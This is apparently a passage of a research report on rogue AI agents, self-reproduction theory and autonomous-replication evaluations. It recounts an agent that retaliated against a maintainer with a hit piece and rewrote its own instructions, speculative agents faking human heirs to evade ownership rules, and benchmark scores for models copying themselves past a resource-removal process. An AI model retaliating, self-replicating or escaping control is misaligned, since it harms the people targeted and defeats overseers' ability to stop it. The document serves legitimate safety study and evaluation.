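These anecdotes come from a platform that claims more than 89,000 agents, and they don't show how many of those agents cover their costs. They do suggest that ITWeb's list leaves out the hardest item, finding customers.

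### An agent that nobody claimed

The bottom row of the table has no well-sourced example. MJ Rathbun comes close, and the case illustrates why abandonment is hard to confirm.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the popular Python library Matplotlib, rejected a code change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent went through his earlier contributions and published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. It then kept submitting code to other projects. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still running and that nobody had taken responsibility for it.

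Shambaugh examined the public record of the agent's activity on GitHub, where it submitted its code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the agent was active for 59 hours straight and published its attack on him eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. He also asked everyone who ran an agent on OpenClaw, the software behind this one, to check whether it was theirs, and suggested a way for the owner to prove ownership anonymously.

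After six days the operator came forward anonymously. In AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes someone who had been present throughout but was hardly involved. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They told it to write its own reminders and to keep a blog, which they read to avoid getting messages from it. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, and that they had told the agent to act more professionally after hearing of the angry reaction. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its account became inactive.

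If the operator's account is true, this was neglect rather than abandonment, because somebody could read what the agent was doing and turn it off but chose not to for six days. The account is hard to check because the operator is anonymous and the only public log is the activity on GitHub. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

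During those six days, outsiders could not have distinguished this agent from one whose operator had died. The usual signs that an agent has been abandoned are that it runs constantly and that appeals to its operator go unanswered, but both also occur when a living operator does not want to be found.

The case also suggests that an owner who returns to a neglected agent may not regain control at once. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that defined its personality, and its operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been introduced or altered. After a year away, an owner might find that an agent has instructions no human wrote.

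In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine AI agents that keep running on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by thousands of independent computers, after their owners are gone. The paper is speculative design, an exercise in inventing a future to find its problems, so it is not evidence that such agents exist. Such an agent might hold its own money and buy its own computing. Its owner can die, lose the keys, or be an online collective whose members lose interest. Nothing on the blockchain records the owner's absence, and the agent goes on trading. Nobody monitors or corrects it any more, so any drift in its behaviour goes unnoticed and accumulates. Hu and Fangting call the result "feralized", after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild.

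Hu and Fangting base the premise on Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose language-model agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and breed successors. Some agents have died out under market pressure. Spore.fun makes the economic part of the story more credible, but Hu and Fangting only imagine a founder's death or disappearance.

Their remedy is an invented technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways around it. In the last one, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks and names a human it has made up as heir. The records would then show a verified owner who doesn't exist. Requiring every agent to have an owner on paper therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone is responsible for it.

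### Who knows about the agent and who has its records

An agent's origin affects who is likely to find it. If an agent escapes, the developer or tester who wanted it contained will look for it once they learn it is gone, but a victim may find it first, as Hugging Face did in July. Someone who releases an agent knows it exists and may hide this or publicize it, as ChaosGPT's user did on YouTube. The people who knew about an abandoned agent have stopped checking on it, so a stranger will probably notice it first.

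People who encounter an agent can seldom tell which of these kinds it is. Dagens PS describes agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to collect data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. Volunteers concluded that the agents were running on Tencent's cloud service. The volunteers hid a tip about a free AI service in their preliminary report, and the agents began writing to the service's mailbox, which the volunteers controlled. On 16 October 2026, Tencent's AI unit confirmed that the activity came from an evaluation of another organisation's model, in which the agents had browsed in unplanned ways. The agents had an operator throughout, but the people watching them had no way to know that.

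The available records depend more on where the model runs than on how control over it ended. A developer that runs the model can go back through its logs, even months later. OpenAI did this after the summer's incidents. In a statement that the blogger thezvi quoted in *What Also Happened*, it said it had notified dozens of outside parties whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they had affected. Such a review depends on one company having all the records. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so none of them had all the records in that case.

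When an agent runs from published weights on a private machine, there may be no provider, and the only full record is whatever the operator keeps. Investigators learned how the criminal's agent had attacked the telecommunications company because the criminal had left more than 70 session transcripts in an unprotected folder. Without the transcripts, they would have had only the traces the agent left on its victims' systems.

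### Recalling the weights and ending the agent

A developer can cut off an agent's access to a closed model by refusing to run the model, but it cannot recall weights that somebody has copied out or that it has published. Taking down the official download would leave existing copies working. Shambaugh found that several commercial chatbots refused to discuss his case because their safety filters ended the conversation. He thought such restraint was important but would not help against open models on people's own computers. The power to stop an agent running on such a model lies with whoever has the machine, whether the agent escaped, somebody released it or its owner forgot it.

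How control ended has more effect on whether anyone will resist a shutdown. The developer of an escaped agent normally wants it stopped and can tell investigators how it works. At least one person wanted a released agent to keep running, and that person might pay its bills or restart it. Hu and Fangting point out that a blockchain agent becomes dormant when its money runs out, and anyone can revive it by sending it funds, even decades later. They accept that outsiders could still isolate such an agent, for example if the companies that issue digital currencies froze its money.

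Nobody need object if a cloud host deletes the abandoned bookkeeping agent, but getting someone to delete it is difficult. ITWeb complains that the law always responds to harm by an agent by looking for whoever deployed it, and for an abandoned agent that could be a dead person or a dissolved company. However, Hu and Fangting expect that some people would defend an ownerless agent as digital wildlife. They compare abandoned agents to the mustangs of the American West, feral horses that the law protects as heritage.

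## The mathematics of programs that copy themselves

If a rogue agent runs on a single server, the server's owner can end it by deleting it, but not once the agent has a working copy somewhere else. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the difficulty of self-reproduction is in the word "self", though it acknowledges that the task can seem trivial because anyone with a computer can duplicate a file. When somebody duplicates a file, the operating system does the work. A self-reproducing machine has to do the copying itself, and it was once unclear whether any machine could.

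### A plan that contains itself

A machine that builds something needs a plan of it. If the machine builds a complete copy of itself, and the plan is one of its parts, the plan has to include a plan of the plan. That second plan has to include a third, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann put numbers on the problem. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, treated a machine as a pattern on an endless grid of square cells, each of which could be in one of 29 states. Arthur Burks edited and completed the book after von Neumann's death. To describe a machine in a rectangle of *a* by *b* cells, von Neumann listed the state of every cell and six numbers for the machine's size and position, with a punctuation mark after each entry. The description therefore takes up at least

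2*ab* + 12 cells.

A machine ten cells wide and ten high has 100 cells, and its description has at least 212, so the description cannot fit inside the machine. Enlarging the machine to make room only lengthens the description.

Von Neumann also asked, more generally, whether a machine can build something as complicated as itself. Machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, but living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over the course of evolution, much more complicated ones. He concluded that there must be a threshold of complexity. A machine below it can build only simpler things, while a machine above it can build things at least as complicated as itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

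### Von Neumann's solution

Von Neumann explained his way around the regress in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He imagined a machine floating among loose parts, with a tape attached that carries a coded description. If X is any machine, Φ(X) is the tape that describes it. The self-reproducing machine has three components:

- A is a *constructor*. Given Φ(X), it collects parts and builds X, and it uses up the tape as it goes.
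- B is a *copier*. Given any tape, it uses up the tape and produces two identical ones, without following the instructions on them.
- C is a *controller*. It switches A and B on in the right order.

Von Neumann's constructor resembles Alan Turing's universal computing machine, as *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* points out. Turing's machine can carry out any computation from a description of it, and the constructor can build any machine from a description.

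None of the components can reproduce without the others. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that a constructor working alone from its own description builds another constructor but doesn't copy the tape, so the second constructor can't build anything until somebody supplies a new tape.

To make the whole machine reproduce, von Neumann attached a tape that describes all three components. The process then runs as follows:

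1. The machine starts as (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C).
2. The controller starts the copier, which turns the tape into two copies of Φ(A + B + C).
3. The controller starts the constructor, which uses up one copy and builds a new A + B + C.
4. The controller attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.

The result is a second (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C), which can reproduce in the same way. The parent has lost its tape, but Burks noted that if the copier makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and can reproduce more than once.

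There is no regress, because the tape describes only the machine and not the tape itself. The new machine gets its tape from the copier, which can duplicate a tape of any length without needing a description of it. The machine uses one description in two ways, first as data to copy and then as instructions to follow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox. The argument is also not circular, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any X before he chose A + B + C as the X.

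Von Neumann's copier reads a description of the machine from a tape, though examining the machine directly might seem simpler. He objected that examining a working machine means testing its parts, and a test might set some of them off and change the machine during the inspection. The tape does not change while the copier reads it. He also thought that any method for copying a machine without a description would probably run into logical contradictions.

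The same design can be very compact in software. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) presents a program of 27 instructions that reproduces its host, a simple artificial neural network with memory. Twenty instructions decode a recipe for the host, one rewinds the tape, and six then copy the recipe. Every generation is identical to the one before. But the program outputs only a complete specification of the next machine, and a separate step has to turn it into a running one.

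### Changes that offspring inherit

Von Neumann then added a fourth component, D, which can be any machine at all. If the tape describes D as well, the machine builds D into its offspring:

(A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + Φ(A + B + C + D)

Suppose D is a machine that keeps a firm's accounts. It has no role in reproduction, but every descendant will have a copy of it. If an accident changes the tape's description of D to that of a machine that rounds every sum up, the next generation will round up, and so will its descendants, because the copier duplicates the altered tape. If the accident damages D itself but not the tape, the offspring are normal.

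A random change to A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change to the part of the tape that describes them produces sterile offspring. Only the description of D can vary freely. Von Neumann compared these changes with biological mutations, which are also usually fatal but occasionally pass to later generations.

Von Neumann required that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on changes, partly to exclude crystals. A growing crystal makes more of the same crystal, so it reproduces itself by a naive definition. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* adds that he knew his design was not the simplest way to make something that merely copies itself. He wanted to know what matter needed in order to evolve.

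### Kleene's theorem and a two-line quine

A program that copies itself needs access to its own text, and the logician Stephen Kleene had proved in 1938 that this is always possible. His second recursion theorem says, roughly, that a programmer can write any program as if it already had a copy of its own text to work with. Let φₑ(x) stand for the result of running program *e* on input *x*. For every computable procedure *f* that takes two inputs, there is a program *e* such that

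φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every x.

The procedure *f* can do anything computable with the text it receives, such as count its letters, encrypt it or send it to another machine. The theorem guarantees that some program does the same with its own text.

The proof is short. If *p* is a program that takes two inputs, let *s*(*p*) be the program that takes one input *x* and runs *p* on the pair (*p*, *x*), so that *p* receives its own text. Producing *s*(*p*) from *p* is a mechanical edit. Now let *m* be a program that takes a pair (*p*, *x*) and computes *f*(*s*(*p*), *x*), and let *e* be *s*(*m*). Then

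φₑ(x) = φₘ(m, x) = f(s(m), x) = f(e, x).

In the second expression, *m* is both the program that runs and part of its input. Von Neumann used his tape in the same two ways.

If *f* ignores *x* and simply returns the text, *e* is a program that prints itself. Programmers call this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
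print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name *s*. The template has a gap, marked %r, for a quoted piece of text. In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of *s* and prints the result, which is the original two lines. The program therefore uses the same text both as instructions (the template) and as data (the text that fills the gap).

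The program is harmless because it only prints text on a screen, and the printed copy does nothing until somebody saves and runs it. To make the program spread, *f* would also have to write the text somewhere else and start it running there. The theorem allows this if the computer can do it. The computer scientist Jean-Yves Marion places Kleene's theorem, along with Turing's universal machine, at the core of the study of self-reproducing machines.

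### When copying is trivial

In some self-copying systems, the rules of the environment do almost all of the copying. *From Idea to Reality* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes the work of Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 became the first person to run experiments in artificial evolution on a computer. In his earliest version, worked out by hand on graph paper, whole numbers occupied a row of squares. At each step, the rules placed another 3 three squares away from each 3, and another 5 five squares away from each 5.

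Von Neumann's machine, at the other extreme, contains a constructor that can build any machine. Taylor and Dorin put the size of the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells. No computer of the 1950s could simulate the machine, and the first implementation, slightly simplified, came in 1995.

In 1984, the computer scientist Christopher Langton published a design that falls between these extremes. His loop is a small square ring in a grid of cells, with an arm extending from one corner. A sequence of signals circulates inside the ring. Each time a signal reaches the base of the arm, it splits into two copies, and one continues around the ring while the other travels down the arm. At the tip, the signals make the arm grow or turn left. After the sequence has gone round four times, the arm has closed into a second ring with its own circulating signals, and the two rings separate. The original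 loop has 86 cells, and the process takes 151 steps.

Langton's loop can build only copies of itself. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Langton with showing that self-reproduction does not require a universal constructor. Langton still considered the loop's self-reproduction nontrivial because its own signals direct the copying and serve both as instructions, at the tip of the arm, and as data, where they split.

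The test is a good one, but it allows for degrees. Langton designed the rules of the grid to make his loop work, and under different rules the same 86 cells would probably do nothing. Still, the loop relies on its world somewhat less than the number 3, which relies on it for everything. The loop also counts against von Neumann's guess that a machine needs millions of parts to build its equal, because it has only 86 cells. The comparison is loose, though, because his guess was about mechanical parts such as girders and artificial muscles.

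### Cohen's viruses

Fred Cohen applied these ideas to ordinary computers in *Computer Viruses* (1987), a paper he first presented in 1984. The paper defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, which may have changed. By this definition, the Xerox worms were not viruses, because they moved between computers without altering other programs. A virus does not have to cause harm. Cohen described one that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space and attaches itself to it so that it can unpack the program later.

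He and his colleagues also tested the idea. He thought of the first experimental virus on 3 November 1983, and Leonard Adleman, his doctoral supervisor, suggested the name. The virus took eight hours to write. In five authorised attacks on a shared Unix computer, it gave the attacker full control every time in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

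Cohen also gave a formal definition, based on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Let *M* be such a machine and *V* a set of finite sequences of symbols. *V* is a *viral set* for *M* if every sequence *v* in *V* meets this condition:

> Whenever *M* begins to read *v* in its starting state, it later writes some sequence *v*′, also in *V*, on a part of the tape that does not overlap *v*.

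If *V* has only one member, *v*′ must be an exact copy of *v*. If it has many, a virus can turn into a different virus, as long as the new one is also in *V*. The formal version doesn't mention host programs, so it also covers worms.

Whether a sequence is a virus therefore depends on the machine. Cohen proved that every finite sequence is a virus on some machine, that on some machines every sequence is a virus, and that on others none is. The bookkeeping agent's files would likewise do nothing on a computer that lacked the software to run them.

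But the formal definition covers too much. Suppose a machine adds a few symbols after whatever it reads and then stops. The set of all short sequences can then count as viral, because each symbol the machine adds is itself a short sequence. Few people would call this copying. Cohen acknowledged a similar problem with his informal definition, under which a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself.

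### Why no program detects every virus

Cohen showed that no program can always correctly determine whether another program is a virus. Suppose such a program, Detect, existed. Cohen described a program that runs Detect on itself, then does nothing if Detect returns "virus" and infects another program if it returns "not a virus". Detect would be wrong in both cases.

The program in this argument must give its own text to Detect, and Kleene's theorem shows that it can. Let *f*(*p*, *x*) be the procedure that runs Detect on *p* and infects another program only if the answer is "not a virus". The theorem guarantees that there is a program *e* that follows this procedure with its own text in place of *p*.

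The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but detectors can still be useful. Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus. His example virus marked infected files with the line "1234567", so a short program could refuse to run any file containing that line. The virus's author could then change the line, and the defender could update the check. A defender can also accept some false alarms, or prevent infection by isolating computers. Cohen considered isolation the only policy then known to be safe, but unacceptable to people who want to share work.

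Watching what programs do instead of reading their text doesn't help. A compiler, for example, produces a new compiler only when it receives certain inputs, so predicting whether it will do so means analysing those inputs, which brings back the original problem.

### Adleman's functions

Adleman (1988), in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, replaced the tape with functions. He treated a virus as a computable function *v* that takes any program *i* and returns an infected version, *v*(*i*). Let *c* stand for everything stored on the computer, both data and programs. For each *c*, an infected program must do one of two things:

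- It *injures*, which means that it performs some task of the virus's own, regardless of which program it infected: φᵥ₍ᵢ₎(c) = φᵥ₍ⱼ₎(c) for all programs *i* and *j*.
- It *infects or imitates*, which means that it produces the same result as the original program, φᵢ(c), except that *v* may have infected some of the programs in that result.

This captures how a virus can hide, since a user who opens an infected word processor usually finds that it works and doesn't see the infection happen. Adleman divided viruses into four classes by whether they ever injure and whether they ever infect.

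| | Never infects | Infects |
|---|---|---|
| **Never injures** | Benign | Disseminating |
| **Injures** | Epeian | Malicious |

The Epeian class takes its name from Epeius, who built the Trojan horse. An Epeian virus does damage but doesn't spread, so Adleman's definition of a virus includes programs that never copy themselves. *Computer Viruses* (2019) covers only programs that replicate, though it notes that including programs that don't extends the theory to malicious software in general.

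According to *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), Adleman also used Kleene's theorem to construct a program that met his definition of a virus, and later researchers classified viruses by the variants of the theorem needed to construct them.

Adleman's classes separate spreading from doing harm, but the functions don't specify how the copying happens. A virus that contains its own copying routine and one that uses the operating system's could be the same function.

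### How much help a copy needs

In the late 2000s, Matt Webster and Grant Malcolm, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, listed the actions in a reproducer's life cycle and classified the reproducer by whether it could carry them all out alone or depended on something else for some of them. They used the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an *affordance*, an action that one thing makes possible for another. For example, an operating system affords a virus the ability to read data from the disk.

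*Formalization of malware through process calculi* (2009) makes a similar division in more detail. It separates replication into three tasks: accessing the virus's own code, copying it, and finding a target. The virus always searches for targets itself, but the system may provide services for either, both, or neither of the other two tasks, which gives four classes. A virus in any class can replicate only if the system provides the services it needs and has valid targets.

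The classification is useful for defence because monitoring software can watch the services that a virus requests from the operating system. A virus that does more of the work internally leaves less activity to monitor. But how a virus is classified depends on where the analyst draws the line between a program and its surroundings. Every program needs a processor, for example, so a virus counts as independent only if the analyst disregards its need for one.

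The same comparison can be applied, loosely, to the earlier examples.

| Replicator | What it contributes | What its surroundings supply |
|---|---|---|
| Barricelli's number 3 | Its value | The rule that copies it |
| The quine | A template and a command to print it | The Python language; somebody to save and run the copy |
| Langton's loop | Signals that direct the copying | Suitable grid rules and empty space |
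| Cohen's virus | A routine that finds and infects programs | An operating system, programs it can alter, and people who run them |
| Von Neumann's machine | Constructor, copier, controller and tape | Loose parts and energy |

An AI agent could be anywhere from the middle of this table downwards, depending partly on whether it has its own copy of the model's weights or needs a provider to run the model.

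### Copies that can evolve

Taylor and Dorin distinguish *standard-replicators*, which only copy themselves, from *evo-replicators*, whose copies can vary and pass on their variations, so they can evolve. They add a third type, the *maker-replicator*, which can also manufacture other things. A quine is a standard-replicator, while von Neumann's machine with the extra part D is both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator.

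Barricelli's experiments suggest that inherited variation alone does not produce much evolution. In his early experiments, when two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation. The population adapted to its conditions and then stabilized. Barricelli complained that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers", however often they mutated.

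He then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. The numbers formed groups that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. In later experiments he made rival groups play a simple game for disputed squares. Some groups improved at the game over generations, though results varied between runs, and a parasite disrupted progress in at least one.

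Ordinary software seldom evolves like this, because computers copy files almost perfectly and a random error usually breaks a program. Variation generally has to be deliberate. Cohen described an "evolutionary" virus that inserts random, useless statements between its working ones. Its copies look different from one another but act the same, which makes them harder to detect. He expected programs to be more likely to survive if they became harder to attack. Marion mentions that people also update viruses with patches and new functions. An AI agent might also adapt by rewriting its own plans or code, but it doesn't need to copy itself to do this.

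### Parts, energy and repair

A program needs no intelligence to copy itself. Some of Cohen's viruses were under 100 bytes long. An AI agent's ability to copy its files to another machine is therefore weak evidence about its other abilities, although a clever agent might find opportunities to copy itself that a fixed program would miss.

The theory also leaves out most of what a copy needs after it is made. Von Neumann's first machine floats in an unlimited supply of parts. He put off the question of fuel and may have meant to add a battery later. Taylor and Dorin point out that his design cannot maintain itself, so outside damage could easily disable it. Von Neumann did insist that nobody can judge a machine's quality or speed without specifying its environment.

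A virus runs on machines that other people pay for, at least until they notice and remove it, but an agent that rents a server has to find the money to pay for it. An exact copy of the bookkeeping agent on a rented server would fully meet von Neumann's standard, but it would stop running when the rent money ran out.

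## Replication, adaptation and self-improvement as separate abilities

To outlast its prepaid rent, a copy of the bookkeeping agent would have to earn money, and to find another way of earning it when the first one failed. Kinniment and colleagues put these abilities together with copying in 2023 under the name autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. By their definition, an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

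- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online;
- turn its money or other assets into additional computing power;
- set itself up on new machines, weights and scaffold included, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to a different one.

The third item combines two abilities. An agent could be good at installing a program on a new server, which is routine work for a system administrator, and still be hopeless at improving a language model, which is research.

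The list leaves out escape because a model wouldn't need to escape if its weights were leaked or stolen. Kinniment and colleagues also wanted a measure that would still hold if a thief trained the model further and brought out abilities that its developer never saw. Better security around the weights therefore makes a model less likely to use its ARA abilities outside its developer's systems, but doesn't reduce the abilities themselves.

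They worried mainly about how ARA would affect other safety assessments. An evaluator can estimate what one supervised agent might do in a week. It is much harder to estimate the most that thousands or millions of copies could do if they run for years, spend their income on faster hardware and better scaffolds, and perhaps train more capable successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

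### The pilot of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues tested their four agents on 12 tasks, all of which they considered easier than ARA. The easiest was finding a password in a folder. Others included listing the BBC's most-read articles, making a phone call through an online service and counting the dogs in a picture. Retraining a small language model to handle longer texts was among the hardest.

The four agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three. All four found a password, but there were eight tasks, out of 12, that no agent completed, including counting dogs. When the models refused to do unethical tasks, human overseers overrode the refusals, because the pilot tested ability rather than willingness.

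Most of the failures were failures to adapt. The agents often wrote sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, then got stuck when something went wrong. One agent ended up repeating the same actions in a loop in more than half of its unfinished tasks. Other agents blamed a password when the fault was in their own code. One agent, told to deceive a particular student who had agreed to take part, researched a different person with the same name. Another, told to make sure its scaffold would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

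Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but they did not extend the conclusion to the next generation of models. The released version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, possibly because of training unrelated to ARA. By October 2026 the scores were of historical interest only, though the definition and the style of testing lasted longer.

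### A sharper threshold

The phrase "to the extent that" makes ARA a matter of degree, which makes it hard for a developer to know when to stop. Hjalmar Wijk, one of Kinniment's co-authors, therefore tried to define a threshold in 2023. He presented it as a rough personal draft, not the organisation's position.

Wijk's agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine, internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffold, some money and a few other modest resources. It has to pay for and create replicas of itself without help. This means earning more than it spends on upkeep, buying computing power with the surplus, installing itself on the new machines and fixing whatever breaks. Each replica must end up with roughly the resources that the first agent had. An agent that spent everything on making one copy and left it with no money would fail, because the copy could not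 repeat the process.

The agent also has to cope with "reasonable distributional shifts". A distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it runs in. As a rough guide, Wijk includes changes that one might expect over a year, or that society could make for well under $1 billion. For example, a few large banks might tighten their identity checks, a competitor might take the agent's customers, or a bug might appear in the agent's scaffold. The agent needs to handle only a few of these changes at a time. It doesn't have to survive in a world where every online action requires biometric proof that a human is behind it.

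Wijk admits that the boundary is loose, but the threshold needs some boundary on which changes an agent must survive. No agent would pass if it had to survive every possible change, while an agent that faced no changes could pass by repeating a single trick someone taught it.

Finally, the agent must be plausibly resilient to opposition. Wijk required it to be able to stay hard to detect, or to draw computing power from sources different enough that it would survive losing one. He was not confident that either ability would be enough against a serious effort to shut the agent down.

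A laboratory cannot test whether an agent would survive a worldwide hunt or earn billions of dollars, so Wijk made four simplifying assumptions:

1. *Scale.* The agent only has to go from one copy to a few. Evaluators assume that it could continue to many.
2. *Opposition.* Its resilience only has to be plausible, and nobody has to demonstrate it against a real adversary.
3. *Change.* Evaluators ignore any change to the world larger than a reasonable distributional shift.
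4. *Circumstances.* Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, evaluators assume that conditions favour the agent.

Wijk calls these assumptions conservative because they err on the side of treating an agent as dangerous. Each one makes the test easier to pass, so an agent that fails is very unlikely to manage ARA in reality, but one that passes might still be stopped when cloud hosts close its accounts. The first assumption leaves out the most, since whether a few copies would become many depends on how quickly people remove them.

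Even the simplified test would be expensive and involve many judgement calls, so Wijk also sketched some shorter tasks. Almost any agent capable of ARA should be able to open an email account, install an open language model on a server and fix a minor bug in its own web browser, though passing all three would be only weak evidence that an agent is capable of ARA. A second group of tasks is borderline, such as building a website that a client would pay about $2,000 for. An agent might lack any one of the skills in this group and still be capable of ARA, because it could find a way round the gap. A third group is well beyond the threshold for ARA, such as founding a company and raising at least $1 million from investors who don't know they are dealing with an AI. Wijk suggested that a developer could set a limit on the borderline tasks, for example that no agent built on its models should pass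 half of them.

### Scores for the parts

Britain's AI Security Institute took up the idea of many small tests in RepliBench, a benchmark that Black and colleagues published in 2025. It has four domains: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a working copy on it, and persisting there. The first is the escape that Kinniment and colleagues had left out. None of the four covers self-improvement.

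The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. Ten tries are generous. If the tries are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten with a probability of

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

This way of scoring a task makes sense if an agent can fail nine times without consequence, but less sense if the first failure alerts somebody.

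Later models scored much higher. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best on the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the stages in sequence and remain undetected. Black and colleagues had not tested the whole sequence either.

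An agent has to complete every stage in sequence, which makes overall success less likely than success at any one stage. For example, if an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of four stages and gets one try at each, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The tasks were also simplified versions of what an agent would face outside the tests, so its real success rate at each stage would probably be lower.

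The institute defines self-replication as a model creating new copies of itself without being explicitly prompted to. This definition includes a tendency as well as an ability. RepliBench tests only the ability, because an evaluator assigns each task, so a model could score 100% and still never copy itself unless asked.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, uses two separate scales, each from 0 to 5. One measures how far a copy gets, from the same folder to whole networks. The other measures how firmly the agent establishes itself on a machine, from a program that ends with its parent process to one that survives in the hardware. Eight models completed 26 of 40 attempts at five fairly easy tasks, none above level 2 on either scale. The benchmark leaves out buying computing power because it was too complicated to simulate.

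The two scales are useful because a program can spread far but last only a minute, or stay on one machine for years. But Raizada and colleagues then combine everything into one score, which also rewards speed, stealth and low resource use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two of the five tasks and tied for the top score of 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and used too many resources. The number of tasks completed is a better guide to which model could copy itself.

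### Where the definitions conflict

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* divides autonomous replication into only two parts: exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights to an external server, and adaptation, in which it adjusts to the environment there. The paper cites Wijk as one of its sources for this division, but his threshold doesn't require exfiltration because his agent starts with a copy of its weights.

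Adaptation also has two meanings. For Wijk, the agent has to keep adjusting as banks, customers and competitors change, whereas in the two-part version it has to adjust to its new surroundings after a move. An agent might manage the second but not the first, for example by running well on a new server but running out of money as soon as it loses a customer.

The table compares what each definition or test includes.

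| Definition or test | Taking its own weights | Money or computing power | Changing course | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wijk's threshold | Starts with a copy | Yes | Yes, within limits | Only as a means of adapting |
| RepliBench | Yes | Yes | In part, as persistence | No |
| Raizada and colleagues | No | No | In part, as persistence | No |
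| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Copies them to other machines | No | Not in the definition, but in the test | No |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | Yes | No | Yes, after a move | No |

These differences affect what the evidence appears to show. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found two studies of autonomous replication that met its criteria. It counts Pan and colleagues (2025), who reported that agents had copied themselves without human help, as weak evidence for the ability, and Black and colleagues as weak evidence against it, because the models fell short on some of the necessary parts. Under the paper's rules, the two cancel out, so the overall rating is "speculative", the lowest available.

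Both studies could be right. As Raizada and colleagues summarise it, Pan's definition requires a separate, running copy with equivalent functions on a device the agent can reach. An agent can meet this definition on a machine somebody has given it and still be unable to buy one. The assessment describes the studies as complementary because Black and colleagues tested many single skills, while Pan and colleagues tested fewer, more complete scenarios. "Speculative" is therefore a fair rating for ARA as a whole, but too low for copying alone. The rating also covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

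### Agents that copied but did not change course

An experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory separates copying from adapting more clearly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines self-replication as deploying a complete replica onto other machines or clusters (groups of computers managed as one) without human supervision. In the experiment, each agent ran as a service on a cluster. Its instructions were to keep the service available, while an automated process kept removing instances of it to free resources.

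An agent could add instances to the existing service, but the process would then remove them again. It could solve the problem only by setting up a new, separate service that the process was not reducing.

The researchers tested 21 model variants, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Eighteen started at least one new instance in some runs, but only seven ever set up a separate service. The table gives results for some of them.

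| Model | Runs with a new instance | Runs with a separate service |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |

Mistral's model copied itself in every run and never changed its strategy. In one run the paper describes, the Qwen model raised the number of instances to nine, then raised it to nine again after the number fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied itself less often than several of the other models but had by far the highest success rate at the actual task. A test that counted only copies would have ranked these models almost in the wrong order.

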